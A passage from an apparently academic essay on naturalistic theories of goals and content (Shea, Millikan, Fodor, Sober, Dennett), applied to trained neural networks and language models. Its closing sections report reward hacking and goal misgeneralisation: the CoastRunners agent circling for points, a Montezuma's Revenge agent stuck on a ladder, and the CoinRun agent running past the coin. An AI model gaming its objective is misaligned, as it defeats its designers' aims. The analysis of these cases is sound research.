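A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't meet the first condition. If it also closes them when the light changes, it meets the condition to a minimal degree. The marble in the bowl may be robust enough to meet the first condition, but it fails the second because reaching the bottom has never helped a marble to survive. Shea's first condition resembles plasticity and persistence, and the second resembles the selected-effect view. The theory therefore combines two positions that usually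 compete.

A system with a task function represents something only if it also produces the outcome through internal parts that stand in some useful relation to the world. For example, a part's activity might correlate with the presence of food, or the relations among several parts might match the relations among places, as the relations among points on a map do.

#### Swampman's first hour

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, report Shea's view that Swampman's states have no settled content when he forms. On this view, the states can gain content as he interacts with his surroundings, learns from the results and develops stable patterns of success and failure.

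Suppose the first thing Swampman does is reach for a glass of water. His behaviour is already robust, since he would have reached further for a more distant glass and gone to the tap if the glass had been empty. But nothing has stabilised this behaviour, so getting water isn't yet a task function. Then he drinks, and the water helps keep him alive. If he finds one tap dry, he learns to use another. Once his survival and learning have stabilised the behaviour enough, getting water is a task function and his thirst can be about water, even if he has no ancestors or offspring.

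This is easier to accept than the view that Swampman could live for 50 years without ever wanting anything. But it doesn't fully answer the original argument, because a goal still requires some history, even if Shea requires less of it. If a second lightning strike produced an exact copy of Swampman an hour after he appeared, the two would be physically identical, yet on Shea's account the older one might have goals that the newer one lacked. Anyone who rejects such a difference between Davidson and Swampman should reject it here too.

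Shea's theory also does less to settle *which* goal a system has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his way of fixing content resembles Millikan's and Papineau's, so the problem of the infected fly may come back. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether information is useful depends on the choice of task. The texture of a maze's walls is useless information to a rat whose task is to get through the maze, but it could matter if the task is to find food, because a rat that can climb the walls could look for food outside. Getting through the maze and finding food could both be robust and stabilised outcomes in the same rat, so Shea's conditions may leave more than one task, even though they exclude tasks that exist only in an observer's description.

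#### Why the theory suits trained networks

Landau and Keren favour Shea's theory for language models because the models have no biological ancestors. If only evolution could give a state content, a language model's states would have none, just like Swampman's. On Shea's theory, learning and design can also give a network's internal states content, as long as those states reliably help it succeed at something.

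According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shea's account also covers systems with parts too interconnected to divide into Millikan's producers and consumers, as many neural networks seem to have.

Landau and Keren apply the theory to the claim that large models are converging on a single representation of reality. The evidence is that different models arrange the same inputs similarly, so two inputs that are close together in one model tend to be close together in another. Landau and Keren object that this similarity shows nothing definite about what the arrangements represent. To find that out, researchers would have to identify the parts of a model that carry the content and show how those parts contribute to success or failure at a task.

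Baker and colleagues give the example of a network that learned only to name objects. Researchers can read an object's orientation from the network's middle layers, but this alone doesn't show that the network uses that information, let alone that those layers are for representing orientation.

Networks also allow a more ordinary version of Swampman. A copy of a trained network shares the original's history, because training stabilised the parameters that were copied. But suppose a random number generator happened to produce a file with exactly the same parameters. The resulting network would answer every question as the trained one does, but on Shea's account its states would at first represent nothing. Unlike Swampman, it wouldn't learn from being used, because its parameters would stay the same. It could still gain a history if people kept the file because its answers were useful and deleted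 files whose answers were not.

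## Whether these accounts assume the intentionality they explain

People who keep a randomly generated file because they find its answers useful already have purposes. If the file's states get their content from those purposes, the explanation of content relies on minds whose states already have content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theory of how intentionality arises in the first place is circular if the functions it uses depend on other intentional phenomena. Critics suspect that accounts based on attractors, selection or prediction are also circular, though less obviously.

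### Does an observer pick the function?

The philosopher John Searle argued in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) that nature contains causes but no functions. The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, and both are plain facts. When we call pumping its function, Searle thought, we add that pumping serves life, which we value. If we most valued glorifying God with thumping noises, the heart's function would be to thump, and a louder heart would be a better one. On this view, functions depend on observers who value things, and valuing is an intentional state.

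Searle presented this as a dilemma for anyone who hopes to naturalise functions. If we define functions by causes alone, they are just causes, with nothing purposive about them. If we define them by what promotes some set of values, they depend on an observer again.

The other positions face a version of the same charge, because someone has to choose which variables make up the state space and which states count as the target. Rajcic and Søgaard made a similar complaint about measures of goal-directedness.

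An observer chooses how to define a system's error, but only some definitions predict how the system will respond to interference. Suppose people jostle a marble as it rolls about on a level table, and an observer records its position every second. The observer then defines "error" as the marble's distance from its recorded position at each second. The error is zero throughout, so the marble seems to have kept to its course despite the jostling. But if the observer repeats the run with one extra push, the marble leaves the recorded path and nothing brings it back. If the observer defines a heated room's error as its difference from 20 degrees, that definition correctly predicts that the room will return to 20 after someone cools it to 14.

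The same test works for hearts. *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (Sober 2010) describes two experiments, one that stops hearts from pumping but lets them thump, and another that muffles the thump but lets them pump. Only the first would greatly reduce the animals' chances of surviving and reproducing. Those results don't depend on what the experimenters value, so people who worshipped thumping would get the same ones.

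These experiments don't show that survival is worth having, but a selectionist doesn't need them to. The selectionist can accept the first half of Searle's dilemma and say that functions are causes of the kind that explain why a part is there. That will disappoint anyone who, like Bedau, thinks purposes involve value. But naturalising a purposive notion would mean explaining it by causes, so finding only causes is hardly an objection.

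### Fodor on "selection for"

On the selected-effect view, hearts were selected for pumping blood but not for thumping, although they did both. Fodor argued in *Against Darwinism* (2008) that only a mind could make such a distinction true. His example is a grandmother who breeds zinnias to sell. The zinnias that fetch the best price also have the most elaborate roots. She is selecting for price and not for roots because she has price in mind, and she may not even know about the roots. Natural selection has nothing in mind, so it is unclear what could make it selection for one trait rather than the other.

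The difficulty comes from the word "for". If the grandmother selects the expensive zinnias, and those are the ones with elaborate roots, then she selects the ones with elaborate roots. It doesn't follow that she selects *for* elaborate roots. Philosophers call expressions like "selects for" intensional (with an "s"), because replacing one description with another that fits exactly the same things can make a true sentence false. Belief reports are intensional too, since someone can believe that Venus is the Morning Star without believing that it is the Evening Star. Fodor therefore thought that teleosemantics makes no progress, because it explains one intensional notion with another.

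His argument, slightly simplified, runs as follows:

1. Suppose there was selection for one trait but not for another that always accompanied it. Then, if the two had come apart, the first would have spread and the second would not.
2. Only an agent's intentions or general laws about which traits win could make such a claim true.
3. Natural selection is not an agent. Some writers speak of Mother Nature choosing traits, but Mother Nature is a fiction, and "nothing cramps one's causal powers like not existing".
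4. There are probably no such laws, because whether a trait is useful depends on everything around it. Being green helps an animal hide only if its background is green, and even then it may make the animal harder for a mate to find.
5. So nothing makes it true that there was selection for one trait and not the other.

Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini expanded the argument in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). Harnad (2009), in *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution*, sums up part of Fodor's case as "only minds can select" and defends Darwin against it.

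In a reply for the paperback edition, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accept that there is a fact about which of two linked traits causes reproductive success, and that scientists can discover it by experiment. Many reviewers took the book to deny that there is any such fact, a view Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini call preposterous. They claim that natural selection can't run experiments or look inside an animal, so it can only respond to correlations between traits and success. If two traits always occur together, both have the same correlation with success.

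#### Sober's sorting toy

Sober's best-known answer uses a children's toy, a container with several disks inside, one above another, with holes that get smaller from the top disk to the bottom one. It holds large red balls, medium yellow ones and small green ones. If a child turns the toy upside down, shakes it, turns it back and shakes it again, the red balls stay at the top, the yellow ones settle in the middle and the green ones reach the bottom.

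There has been selection *of* green balls and *of* small balls, because the green balls are the small ones. But there has been selection *for* smallness only, because a ball's size gets it through the holes and its colour makes no difference. Sober defines selection for a trait in biology the same way. It occurs in a population if and only if having the trait causes organisms there to reproduce more successfully.

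Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini object that what a sieve selects for depends on its user. Someone sifting flour wants the smallest particles, while someone panning for gold wants the largest. Sober agrees that he chose to count reaching the bottom of his toy as winning. But the toy sorts by size, not colour, whichever outcome counts as winning. Nobody has to make such a choice about organisms, because the ones that survive and reproduce are the ones whose traits spread. This also helps answer Searle, since the same organisms would be left even if nobody valued survival.

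In a footnote to *Against Darwinism*, Fodor had said that the toy sorts as it does because of how it is built, not because of any law of selection, and that it would work just as well with a single ball and no competition. This seems to concede the main point. In the second step of his argument, he held that only intentions or laws could make a claim about selection for a trait true, but a mindless mechanism can do so too. The toy selects for size rather than color because a small red ball would also have fallen through the holes. Similarly, hearts were selected for pumping rather than for making noise because a silent heart that pumped would also have kept its owner alive.

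Sober also doubts the fourth step and gives an example from the biologist Ronald Fisher's work on sex ratios. Suppose 80 males and 20 females mate at random and have 200 young. Each of the young has one father and one mother, so the average male has 2.5 offspring and the average female has ten. If sons and daughters take the same resources to rear, parents that produce daughters will have more grandchildren. So whenever males are in the majority in such a population, there is selection for producing daughters. This general rule holds even in cases that never occur, which is what Fodor wanted from a law. Sober adds that such rules may be true by mathematics alone, but thinks that makes no difference to the argument.

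Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini reply that Sober's definition leaves natural selection with nothing to explain. If "selected for" just means "causes reproductive success", we can't explain why a trait was selected for by saying it caused reproductive success. This is correct, but biologists usually want to explain why animals have the trait *now*. Animals have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, which helped those ancestors reproduce, and this is a substantial explanation.

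Rosenberg (2012) accepts Fodor's reasoning but concludes that our belief in purposes is mistaken, rather than Darwin's theory. He holds that natural selection is the only physical process that can build systems that look purposive, and that nature contains no real purposes.

#### Where the toy stops helping

Sober's test can rule out colour in the toy example because colour plays no part in how the toy sorts. But it can't pick out one link in a chain of useful effects, because every link plays a part. Thirst, for example, spread because it led to drinking, and so to survival and offspring.

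The test doesn't settle what a frog's signal is about either, because a fly's look and its nourishment both contributed to the frog's success. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, describes a popular attempt to choose between them by asking what would have happened if one had occurred without the other. If black dots had usually been pellets, the frog's mechanism would not have evolved. If flies had looked like red triangles, frogs would have evolved to detect red triangles. On this reasoning, the signal is about flies and not black dots.

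The problem is that the same reasoning implies the signal is about food, because if flies had not been food, frogs would have evolved to detect something that was. Artiga reports that *The misuse of Sober's selection for/selection of distinction* (Goode and Griffiths, 1995) extends this reasoning by arguing that if food had not increased fitness, frogs would have evolved to detect whatever did. The frog's signal and every other representation in nature would then mean "fitness-enhancing thing".

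Something besides selection has to stop the series. Millikan and Neander each proposed a rule for frogs and toads that does this, and neither rule needs a mind to apply it. This leaves Fodor with the objection that selection alone doesn't settle a signal's exact content, which is weaker than the charge of circularity.

A few properties can't occur without each other, even in principle. Every closed figure with three straight sides has three angles, so no toy could sort for one and not the other. But a child can count a figure's sides without thinking about its angles. Thoughts seem to distinguish properties that causes can't, which is part of the next objection.

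### Aiming without saying anything

The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin accept that selection can direct an animal's inner states at things in its surroundings, and that these states can fail to perform their function. They call this directedness "Ur-intentionality". But they deny that these states have content, which would mean that they represent things as being a certain way and are therefore true or false. They call the problem of explaining how natural facts could produce content "the hard problem of content". They think teleosemantics can't solve it, and that content depends on social practices.

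In *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, Mann and Pain (2021) find two demands in this objection and answer them separately. The first is that a state with content must be capable of being true or false, and the second is that it must present its object in a particular way.

The objection about truth assumes that teleosemantics starts with a correlation and adds a function. Smoke correlates with fire, for example, and a smoke detector has the function of correlating with fire, but it doesn't obviously follow that the detector's state is true or false. Mann and Pain agree that adding functions to correlations is not enough, but they reply that Millikan's theory doesn't do this. On that theory, the frog's signal has to match the condition under which a strike feeds the frog, however well the two correlate. The signal is true if there is a fly and false if there is only a passing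 shadow. (The toad experiments could not settle whether the condition is "fly" or "food", but that makes no difference here.) Smoke can't be false in this way, because nothing produces smoke to guide anyone's response to it.

One reason to call this truth, and not only a kind of biological success, is that a signal can be true when the system producing it malfunctions and false when the system works properly. If a nerve in the frog's eye misfires just as a fly arrives, the frog's visual system has malfunctioned, but the signal is true and the frog gets its meal. When a healthy frog strikes at a shadow, its visual system is working properly, but the signal is false.

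The philosopher John Haugeland described a harder case. Some birds eat butterflies, and most of the poisonous butterflies in their area are yellow. The birds have evolved to avoid yellow ones, but because of a quirk in their eyes they also avoid a harmless red-and-green striped kind. We would like to say that the birds mistake the stripes for yellow. Haugeland argued that biology can't support this, because it can only count a bird as abnormal by comparison with its species, and every normal bird of this species reacts to the stripes in the same way.

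Mann and Pain answer that Haugeland never shows that the extra standard he wants couldn't come from selection or learning. Millikan's theory also allows a more direct reply. On that theory, the birds' signal presumably means "poisonous", since avoiding a butterfly helped the birds' ancestors only if it was poisonous. If so, every bird of the species is wrong about the striped butterflies and about any harmless yellow ones. Haugeland is right only that the theory gives no reason to say that the birds see stripes *as yellow*.

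The remaining demand concerns ways of presenting an object. Mann and Pain imagine a man, Fred, who is only mildly interested when he reads in the newspaper that Mark Twain has died. Later the grocer tells him that Sam Clemens, a well-loved neighbour, has died, and Fred is upset. He doesn't know that Twain and Clemens are the same man. His two beliefs are true under the same condition, so it seems that something else about their content must explain why only the second upsets him.

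Millikan answers that Fred has two separate mental structures for keeping track of one man. The name "Twain" activates one of them, and the sight of his neighbour activates the other. The grocer's news upsets Fred because it reaches the structure connected to his memories of his neighbour. The two beliefs have the same content but involve different structures. The child who has counted a triangle's sides but not its angles could be in a similar position. A frog probably has only one way of registering a fly, so the problem hardly applies to frogs.

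Mann and Pain also worry that much of this dispute is verbal. Hutto and Myin agree with Millikan about how the frog's eye and tongue evolved and about when a strike fails, but decline to call the signal false. Whether the signal is called false matters less for goals, because a goal has to be something that behaviour can miss, and both sides accept that a frog can miss.

### Content before anything could use it

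Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, asks how any physical system first came to represent something. Wu argues that five major theories of mind, including teleosemantics, can't explain this because each starts with a system that already has the right kind of organisation. Wu compares this to explaining the first thing that copied itself by appealing to genetic copying.

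Wu accepts that natural selection requires no representation. On this diagnosis, the problem lies with the consumer, the further mechanism that must use a state for teleosemantics to apply to it. Wu describes such a mechanism as using these states "as guiding representations". If so, teleosemantics presupposes a user of content when it tries to explain how content arose.

Part of the reply is that explaining what fixes content is a different task from explaining where content came from. A chemist can say what makes a liquid water without knowing how the first water formed. Wu mostly agrees, and doesn't accuse teleosemantics of failing at its own task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, divides that task into two questions, why a state has any content at all and why it has this content rather than another. A theory that answered the first question by assuming a user of content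 would be circular.

It doesn't seem necessary to assume one. Imagine bacteria that live in water where sugar is sometimes present:

1. By a chemical accident, a molecule M forms inside the bacteria whenever there is sugar around. It has no useful effect.
2. A mutation in one bacterium causes M to switch on the production of an enzyme that digests sugar. The others make the enzyme all the time, which wastes energy.
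3. The mutant's descendants inherit the switch and outnumber the rest.
4. The switch now has the function of producing the enzyme when it is useful, and the mechanism that makes M has the function of making it when there is sugar. On Millikan's theory, M represents sugar. If some other chemical causes M to form, M is false.

The use of M begins at step 2, before M represents anything, and we can describe that use fully in chemical terms. Nothing in the bacterium has to treat M *as* a representation.

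This reply has the awkward consequence that bacteria have representations. The philosopher Tyler Burge objects that calling their states representations explains nothing about them that biology doesn't already explain. Some teleosemanticists accept the consequence. Schulte suggests requiring that a sensory system correct for changes in viewpoint, a stricter condition that still requires no mind. For example, the system might respond the same way to a beetle at two distances, even though the beetle makes a larger image in the eye when it is nearer.

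Wu would probably say that M is too simple to count. Wu wants to explain states whose errors count as failures within the system's own organisation, and not only in an outside observer's judgement. A bacterium cannot register its mistake about sugar, whereas a person who finds the fridge empty can correct the belief that it contained milk. Selection can explain the first signals without assuming content, but teleosemantics still needs to explain how such signals developed into beliefs that their holders can correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a closely related problem, how to explain our most sophisticated concepts and capacities, as the most serious objection to these theories.

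### Dennett on derived intentionality

The words on a shopping list are about groceries only because the shopper uses them that way. Philosophers call this derived intentionality. Many, including Searle, hold that the shopper's own thoughts have original intentionality, which does not come from anything else. Dennett denied that anything has original intentionality. If he was right, it is a mistake to look for a first mind that gives everything else its meaning.

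In *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987), Dennett describes an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. Someone moves the machine to Panama, where its new owners choose it because it accepts the quarter-balboa, a local coin of the same size and weight as the quarter. The state that used to mean "quarter" now means "quarter-balboa", although nothing inside the machine has changed, because the state's meaning depends on what the machine is there to do.

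Most people will accept this about drinks machines but insist that their own thoughts are different. Dennett therefore imagined someone who wants to spend several centuries frozen in a capsule and builds a robot to look after the capsule. The robot has to find energy, avoid dangers and deal with other robots in conditions the sleeper can't foresee, so it must be able to make its own plans. Its goals still derive from the sleeper's. Dennett argued that our genes are in much the same position as the sleeper. Natural selection built our bodies and brains in ways that helped copies of those genes to last, so he concluded that our intentionality is as derived as the robot's.

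If everything gets its intentionality from something else that has it, the chain can never end. Dennett answered that it ends in natural selection, which has no intentionality. Selection produces parts that are there for a reason, but nothing ever represented the reason. As with the bacteria, a useful effect comes first and the function follows. "Derived" therefore has two meanings here. The list derives its meaning from a mind that already has meanings, but our thoughts derive theirs from a process that doesn't.

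Fodor objected that this kind of talk again personifies natural selection as Mother Nature. His objection works against anyone who says that natural selection literally wants something. But Dennett needs only the claim that some effects explain why their causes persist, and the objection fails against that claim.

The attribution view faces a second regress. Suppose the tern has a goal only because an observer, Anna, treats it as having one. Anna relies on her own beliefs and purposes when she treats the tern this way. On the same view, she has those only if someone else, say Ben, treats her as an agent, and Ben then needs an interpreter too.

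Dennett can avoid this regress by requiring only that a system be predictable in a certain way, even if nobody predicts it. Like the pattern in the row of dots, the pattern in the tern's behaviour doesn't depend on anyone noticing it, so nobody has to interpret Anna for her to interpret the tern. The regress is a problem only for the stronger theory that interpretation creates the goal.

### A substitution test

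Familiar words such as "respond", "use" and "maintain" can hide a circular definition. One way to check is to take each position's definition of a goal, replace every purposive word with the position's own analysis of it, and see whether any purposive words remain.

| Position | Definition of a goal after the replacements | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Attractor | A small set of states that a system enters from any state in a larger set, and enters again after outside changes within that larger set | A choice of variables and of where the system ends |
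| Selected effect | An effect of earlier behaviour of the same type that caused the genes behind that behaviour to become or stay common | A choice among the effects in a chain |
| Constraint | The continued existence of a group of structures, each of which alters some process without being used up over a given time, and each of which lasts only because of others in the group | A choice of time and of group, and sometimes the word "good" |
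| Attribution | An outcome such that a model in which choices favour that outcome gives the system's actual choices a higher probability than chance does | A choice of possible outcomes and of what counts as a choice |

The attractor definition does not assume intentionality. "Tends towards" can be restated as a claim about which states follow which, and "disturbance" as any outside change to the state. Somebody has to choose the variables, but after that, the equations or an experiment show whether there is an attractor. However, the definition cannot exclude the marble in its bowl, and Bedau's proposal for excluding it would reintroduce the word "good".

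In the constraint definition, we can replace "over the period considered" with an actual length of time, which removes the apparent reference to someone considering it. Skin holds in heat over a minute whether or not anyone has ever thought about minutes. "Good for the organism" is harder to remove. If it means only "keeps the organism going", we can replace it and nothing purposive remains. But García-Valdecasas and Deacon want it to mean more than that, and they offer no further analysis that would let us replace it.

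For selected effects, the test is more interesting when applied to a desire. "Thirst is a desire for water" becomes "thirst is a state of a kind that spread because it led animals to take in water". This contains no purposive words, but it would be equally true if it ended with "survive" or "leave offspring". Papineau's rule about the most immediate effect picks out water, but it relies on a "level of analysis". Analysis is something people do, so the account does seem to depend on an observer here. A defender could replace the phrase with a claim about how the body is built, for example that damage to the stomach leaves the mechanism of thirst intact. It is uncertain whether that would work for every desire.

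The attribution view is most open to the charge of assuming the intentionality it explains when it is put in everyday terms. "The tern wants to reach its breeding ground" becomes "we can predict the tern well by treating it as an agent that wants to reach its breeding ground", which still contains the word "wants". Translating "wants" the same way again only makes the sentence longer. The measure by MacDermott and colleagues removes the word by defining the model agent through the probabilities of its choices and a number for each outcome. Dennett's own procedure has no such replacement, because it begins with what a system ought to believe and want, and he never strictly defined the standard of rationality behind that "ought".

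## What evolved and trained systems aim at

The history of a trained system is much easier to study than the selection that gave terns their habits, which nobody watched. Engineers choose what the system learns from and can repeat the training with one detail changed. Most trained systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called parameters or weights. Training is an automatic search for parameters that improve the network's performance.

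### How training resembles selection

In supervised learning, the training data pair each input with the correct output. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, gives the example of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that gives each of 1,000 categories a probability. The training program then adjusts the network's parameters to make the correct category more probable next time.

For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by a single parameter *w*, which is currently 0.5. For an input of 2 it gives 1, but the correct output is 3, so the squared error is 4. Calculus shows that the squared error changes at a rate of −8 as *w* rises, so the program should increase *w*. If it increases *w* by 0.05 times the size of that rate, or 0.4, *w* becomes 0.9, the output becomes 1.8 and the squared error falls to 1.44. This method, which Flint's square-root program also uses, is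 called gradient descent. Large networks apply it to millions or billions of parameters at once.

In reinforcement learning, nobody supplies the correct output. The system acts, receives a number called a reward, and finds itself in a new situation that depends partly on what it did. It has to learn to collect as much reward as possible over a whole episode, such as a game. This is difficult because a useful action may bring no reward of its own. One method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate *Q* of the total reward that will follow each action *a* in each state *s*. After every action, it corrects the estimate by a fraction of this error:

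R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

*R* is the reward the system has just received, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new state. The factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a simulated mouse has to open a door, which brings no reward, and then eat some cheese, which brings a reward of 10. All estimates start at zero, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and each estimate moves by half the error. On the first run, opening the door produces no error, but eating the cheese produces an error of 10, so the estimate for eating rises to 5. On the second run, opening the door leads to a state with an estimate of 5, so the error is 0.9 × 5, or 4.5, and the estimate for opening the door rises to 2.25. The mouse has begun to value opening the door because of what comes afterwards.

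Butlin compares learning with natural selection. In both, something produces outputs that affect its surroundings, and feedback from those surroundings determines which of its features last. Selection changes how common a trait is in a population, while learning changes the parameters or habits of one system. Either way, what a feature did explains why it exists, as the selected-effect view requires.

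But the program in the example calculated the parameter's value of 0.9 directly, so 0.9 did not outlast other values such as 0.8 or 1.3. This is a problem for Garson's theory, which requires a population whose members affect one another's chances. Shea's task functions avoid the problem, since they need only a process that stabilises an outcome. Reinforcement learning is closer to selection, because the system tries various actions and repeats the ones that worked, much as Garson's infant tries various cries.

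Mutations are random, whereas gradient descent changes weights in whichever direction lowers the error. Goldstein and Levinstein think this difference doesn't matter to teleosemantics. In their view, training is a form of artificial selection, and a configuration of weights has the function of doing whatever reduced the error. That seems right, because on the selected-effect view a feature's function depends on why it lasted, not how it first arose.

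Goldstein and Levinstein also reply to the objection that a language model can't represent the world because its training rewards only predicting the next word. They argue that representing the world may help it predict words. For example, a model that represented some physics would better predict the text of a physics book. Training could then select for those representations as a means to prediction, just as evolution selected for thirst as a means to survival.

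### Butlin on which learners have goals

Butlin agrees that both kinds of training produce functions, but argues that only reinforcement learning produces goals. He starts from Dretske's view that behaviour becomes action when an inner state causes it and learning gave the state that role because of what it indicates. AlexNet seems to meet this condition, since some pattern of activity in the network correlates with pictures of pandas, and training makes the pattern cause the answer "panda" because of that correlation. Yet AlexNet doesn't seem to pursue anything when it classifies images, any more than a heart does when it pumps blood.

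What AlexNet lacks, according to Butlin, is instrumental behaviour, which means producing an output because of what it will make possible later. Its answer to one image has no effect on which image comes next. Butlin therefore proposes that a system is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. Through a process that involves learning, it has come to match at least some of its outputs to its inputs.
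2. This process is influenced by information about how outputs affect later inputs, and its function is to promote a particular kind of feedback over whole episodes.

Butlin also intends this as an account of having goals. The goals belong to the whole system, because it is the whole system that interacts with its environment over an episode.

The account excludes a program that learns which of several slot machines pays best, since playing one machine leaves the situation unchanged. It includes a network that has stopped learning, because past learning still explains what the network does. Swampman would not be an agent when he first formed.

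The hardest case for Butlin is a network trained to mimic a reinforcement learner. Engineers could record what the learner does in every situation and use supervised learning to train a second network to do the same. Butlin holds that only the original is an agent, because later rewards influenced only the original's learning. Those rewards merely help to explain why the mimic's training examples were as they were.

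Butlin's verdict that the mimic has no goals is hard to accept. If the original plays chess, the mimic will also sacrifice its queen to win ten moves later, and it does so because such moves won games for the original. Winning still helps explain the mimic's move, though through a longer causal chain. The verdict also makes whether a copy has goals depend on how it was made. A duplicate of the original's parameters would presumably share its history and its goals, while a network that learned the same moves from a recording would have no goals.

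### Language models, which learn in both ways

A language model first learns to predict the next word in existing text. Butlin considers this very similar to supervised learning, because the text supplies the correct answer and the prediction doesn't affect which text comes next. He concludes that a model with only this training is not an agent, even if it later writes essays by adding each word to its own input. Since people with goals wrote much of the text, such a model resembles the mimic.

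The models most people use have had more training than this. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) lists the typical training stages for leading systems, which include reinforcement learning from people's ratings and from results that a program can check.

Whether this creates goals on Butlin's account depends on how the model is trained and what counts as an output. Suppose a model writes an answer and receives one score for it. If the whole answer counts as a single output, the model is in the same position as the program that plays slot machines. If each word counts as an output, every word changes the next input, and training favours words for what they lead to. The case is much clearer for a model that learns by writing code, running it, reading the error message and trying again. Its outputs plainly affect its later inputs,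 so passing the tests could be its goal.

Butlin also says that a system becomes an agent gradually, as this kind of learning comes to explain more of what it does. A coding model might therefore run its tests in order to pass them, but spell words correctly only because it learned to predict text. Both kinds of training probably influence most of its outputs, so there may be no sharp line between those that serve a goal and those that don't.

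### Whose purpose counts

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a network called SmartCredit that gives a mortgage applicant, Lucie, a score of 550. They ask what could make the score a judgement that Lucie is a high risk, and suggest that it depends on the function of some state of the system. They list three possible sources of that function, without arguing for any of them: the designers' intentions, whatever promotes the AI's equivalent of survival, and the purposes of the people and the AI as a combined system.

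The choice could matter a good deal. Suppose the designers want high scores to go to people who will pay on time, but the bank keeps whichever version of the network makes the most money, and the bank profits from late payers' fees. A high score for a habitual late payer is then a mistake if the designers' intentions count, but it performs its function if the network's survival counts. Appealing to the combined system gives no clear answer until someone decides whether the designers or the bank's managers represent it.

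Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, treats AI systems as artefacts, like Aristotle's example of a bed. On this account, people impose ends on them through design, training and use, and the ends imposed at different levels may conflict. The account fits SmartCredit well, but training can also give a system an end that nobody meant to impose.

### Aim, objective and pursuit

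A trained system's "goal" can mean the designer's aim, the training objective or what the system itself pursues. The training objective is the quantity that training is meant to increase, such as the score in a game.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a case in which the training objective differed from the designers' aim. Researchers wanted an agent that would win boat races in the game CoastRunners, but they rewarded it for its score, which came from hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats and caught fire, but its average score was 20 per cent higher than that of human players.

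Something similar happened when researchers replaced the score of the game Montezuma's Revenge with a reward function that a program had learned. The agent needed to use a ladder on the way to a key. According to *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the learned function rewarded being at the top of the ladder, though the real reward came only later. The agent therefore stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

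In both games, the agent did well on the objective it was given, but the objective was wrong. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls this problem goal misspecification and distinguishes it from goal misgeneralisation, in which the objective is correct but the system learns to pursue something else.

Papineau observed that people pursue short-term goals that only tended to promote reproduction. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) compares trained systems to people in this respect and suggests that such substitutes are often easier to learn, partly because they provide more frequent feedback. For example, a person eats several times a day but may wait decades for a grandchild. The paper also cites earlier work showing that a learner with limited experience can earn more of the true reward by training on a substitute.

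| System | Designer's aim | What training or selection favoured | What the system pursues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners agent | Winning the race | A high score | Hitting targets in the lagoon |
| Montezuma's Revenge agent | Completing the level | A high learned reward | Staying at the top of the ladder |
| Human being | None | Reproductive success | Food, love and much else |

The comparison with evolution is inexact. Natural selection changes genes over many generations, and each person acquires most of their particular desires by learning. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, changes the parameters of the same network that acts. In this respect, a network's reward is more like the pleasure of a meal than the number of a person's descendants. The human case shows that a process can favour one outcome and produce a creature that pursues another, but it is little evidence of how often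 this will happen in networks.

People also take up goals that neither evolution nor a teacher gave them. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) doubts that one ultimate objective, such as reproductive fitness, can account for all intelligence, and proposes a rule by which an agent could choose its own goals. Roughly, the agent prefers goals that will turn out better than it currently estimates. If solving a puzzle is worth 8 and the agent's estimate is 3, the puzzle's appeal is 5. Once the agent learns the puzzle's true value, the appeal drops to zero and the agent looks for another goal. Its goals would keep changing under the same rule.

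### The CoinRun agent

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels, giving it a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In all of these levels, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

They then moved the coin to random places. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ran by the coin to the end of the level. The designers' aim and the training objective were both to get the coin, but the agent seemed to be pursuing something else.

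To find out what the agent was aiming at, Langosco and colleagues let its character pass through the end wall. It ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, so it was apparently trying to go right, not to reach the wall. They also examined the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward and so guides the training of the part that chooses actions. Its estimates were highest at the end wall, and in 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The critic's estimates therefore matched neither the actual reward, which was for the coin, nor the agent's apparent aim of going right.

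The agent did not ignore the coin completely. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible, and their agent missed it less often.

#### What each position implies

On the attractor view, the end of the level looks like the goal, because the character gets there from many positions and despite obstacles. Someone who had seen only the training levels couldn't have told whether the attractor was the coin or the end, since the two were always in the same place. The permeable wall complicates this, because the character no longer settles at the end. Even so, missing the coin isn't a failure on this view, since nothing in the agent's behaviour tends towards it.

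On the selected-effect view, the function of running right is to get the coin, and running right fails when the coin is somewhere else. By Sober's test, training selected *for* getting coins, because the agent would have been rewarded for reaching a coin anywhere and not for reaching the end of a level without one. But if getting the coin were also the agent's goal, the agent would be running past its own goal without slowing down. This is much like the case of Pietroski's kimu, which looked for something red and thereby avoided predators. A selectionist can give the same answer here, that going right is the goal and getting the coin is the later benefit that explains it.

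Teleosemantics also helps explain the critic's errors. The critic's function in training is to estimate future reward, so a high estimate beside a wall with no coin is false, just as a vervet's eagle call is false when a cloud prompts it.

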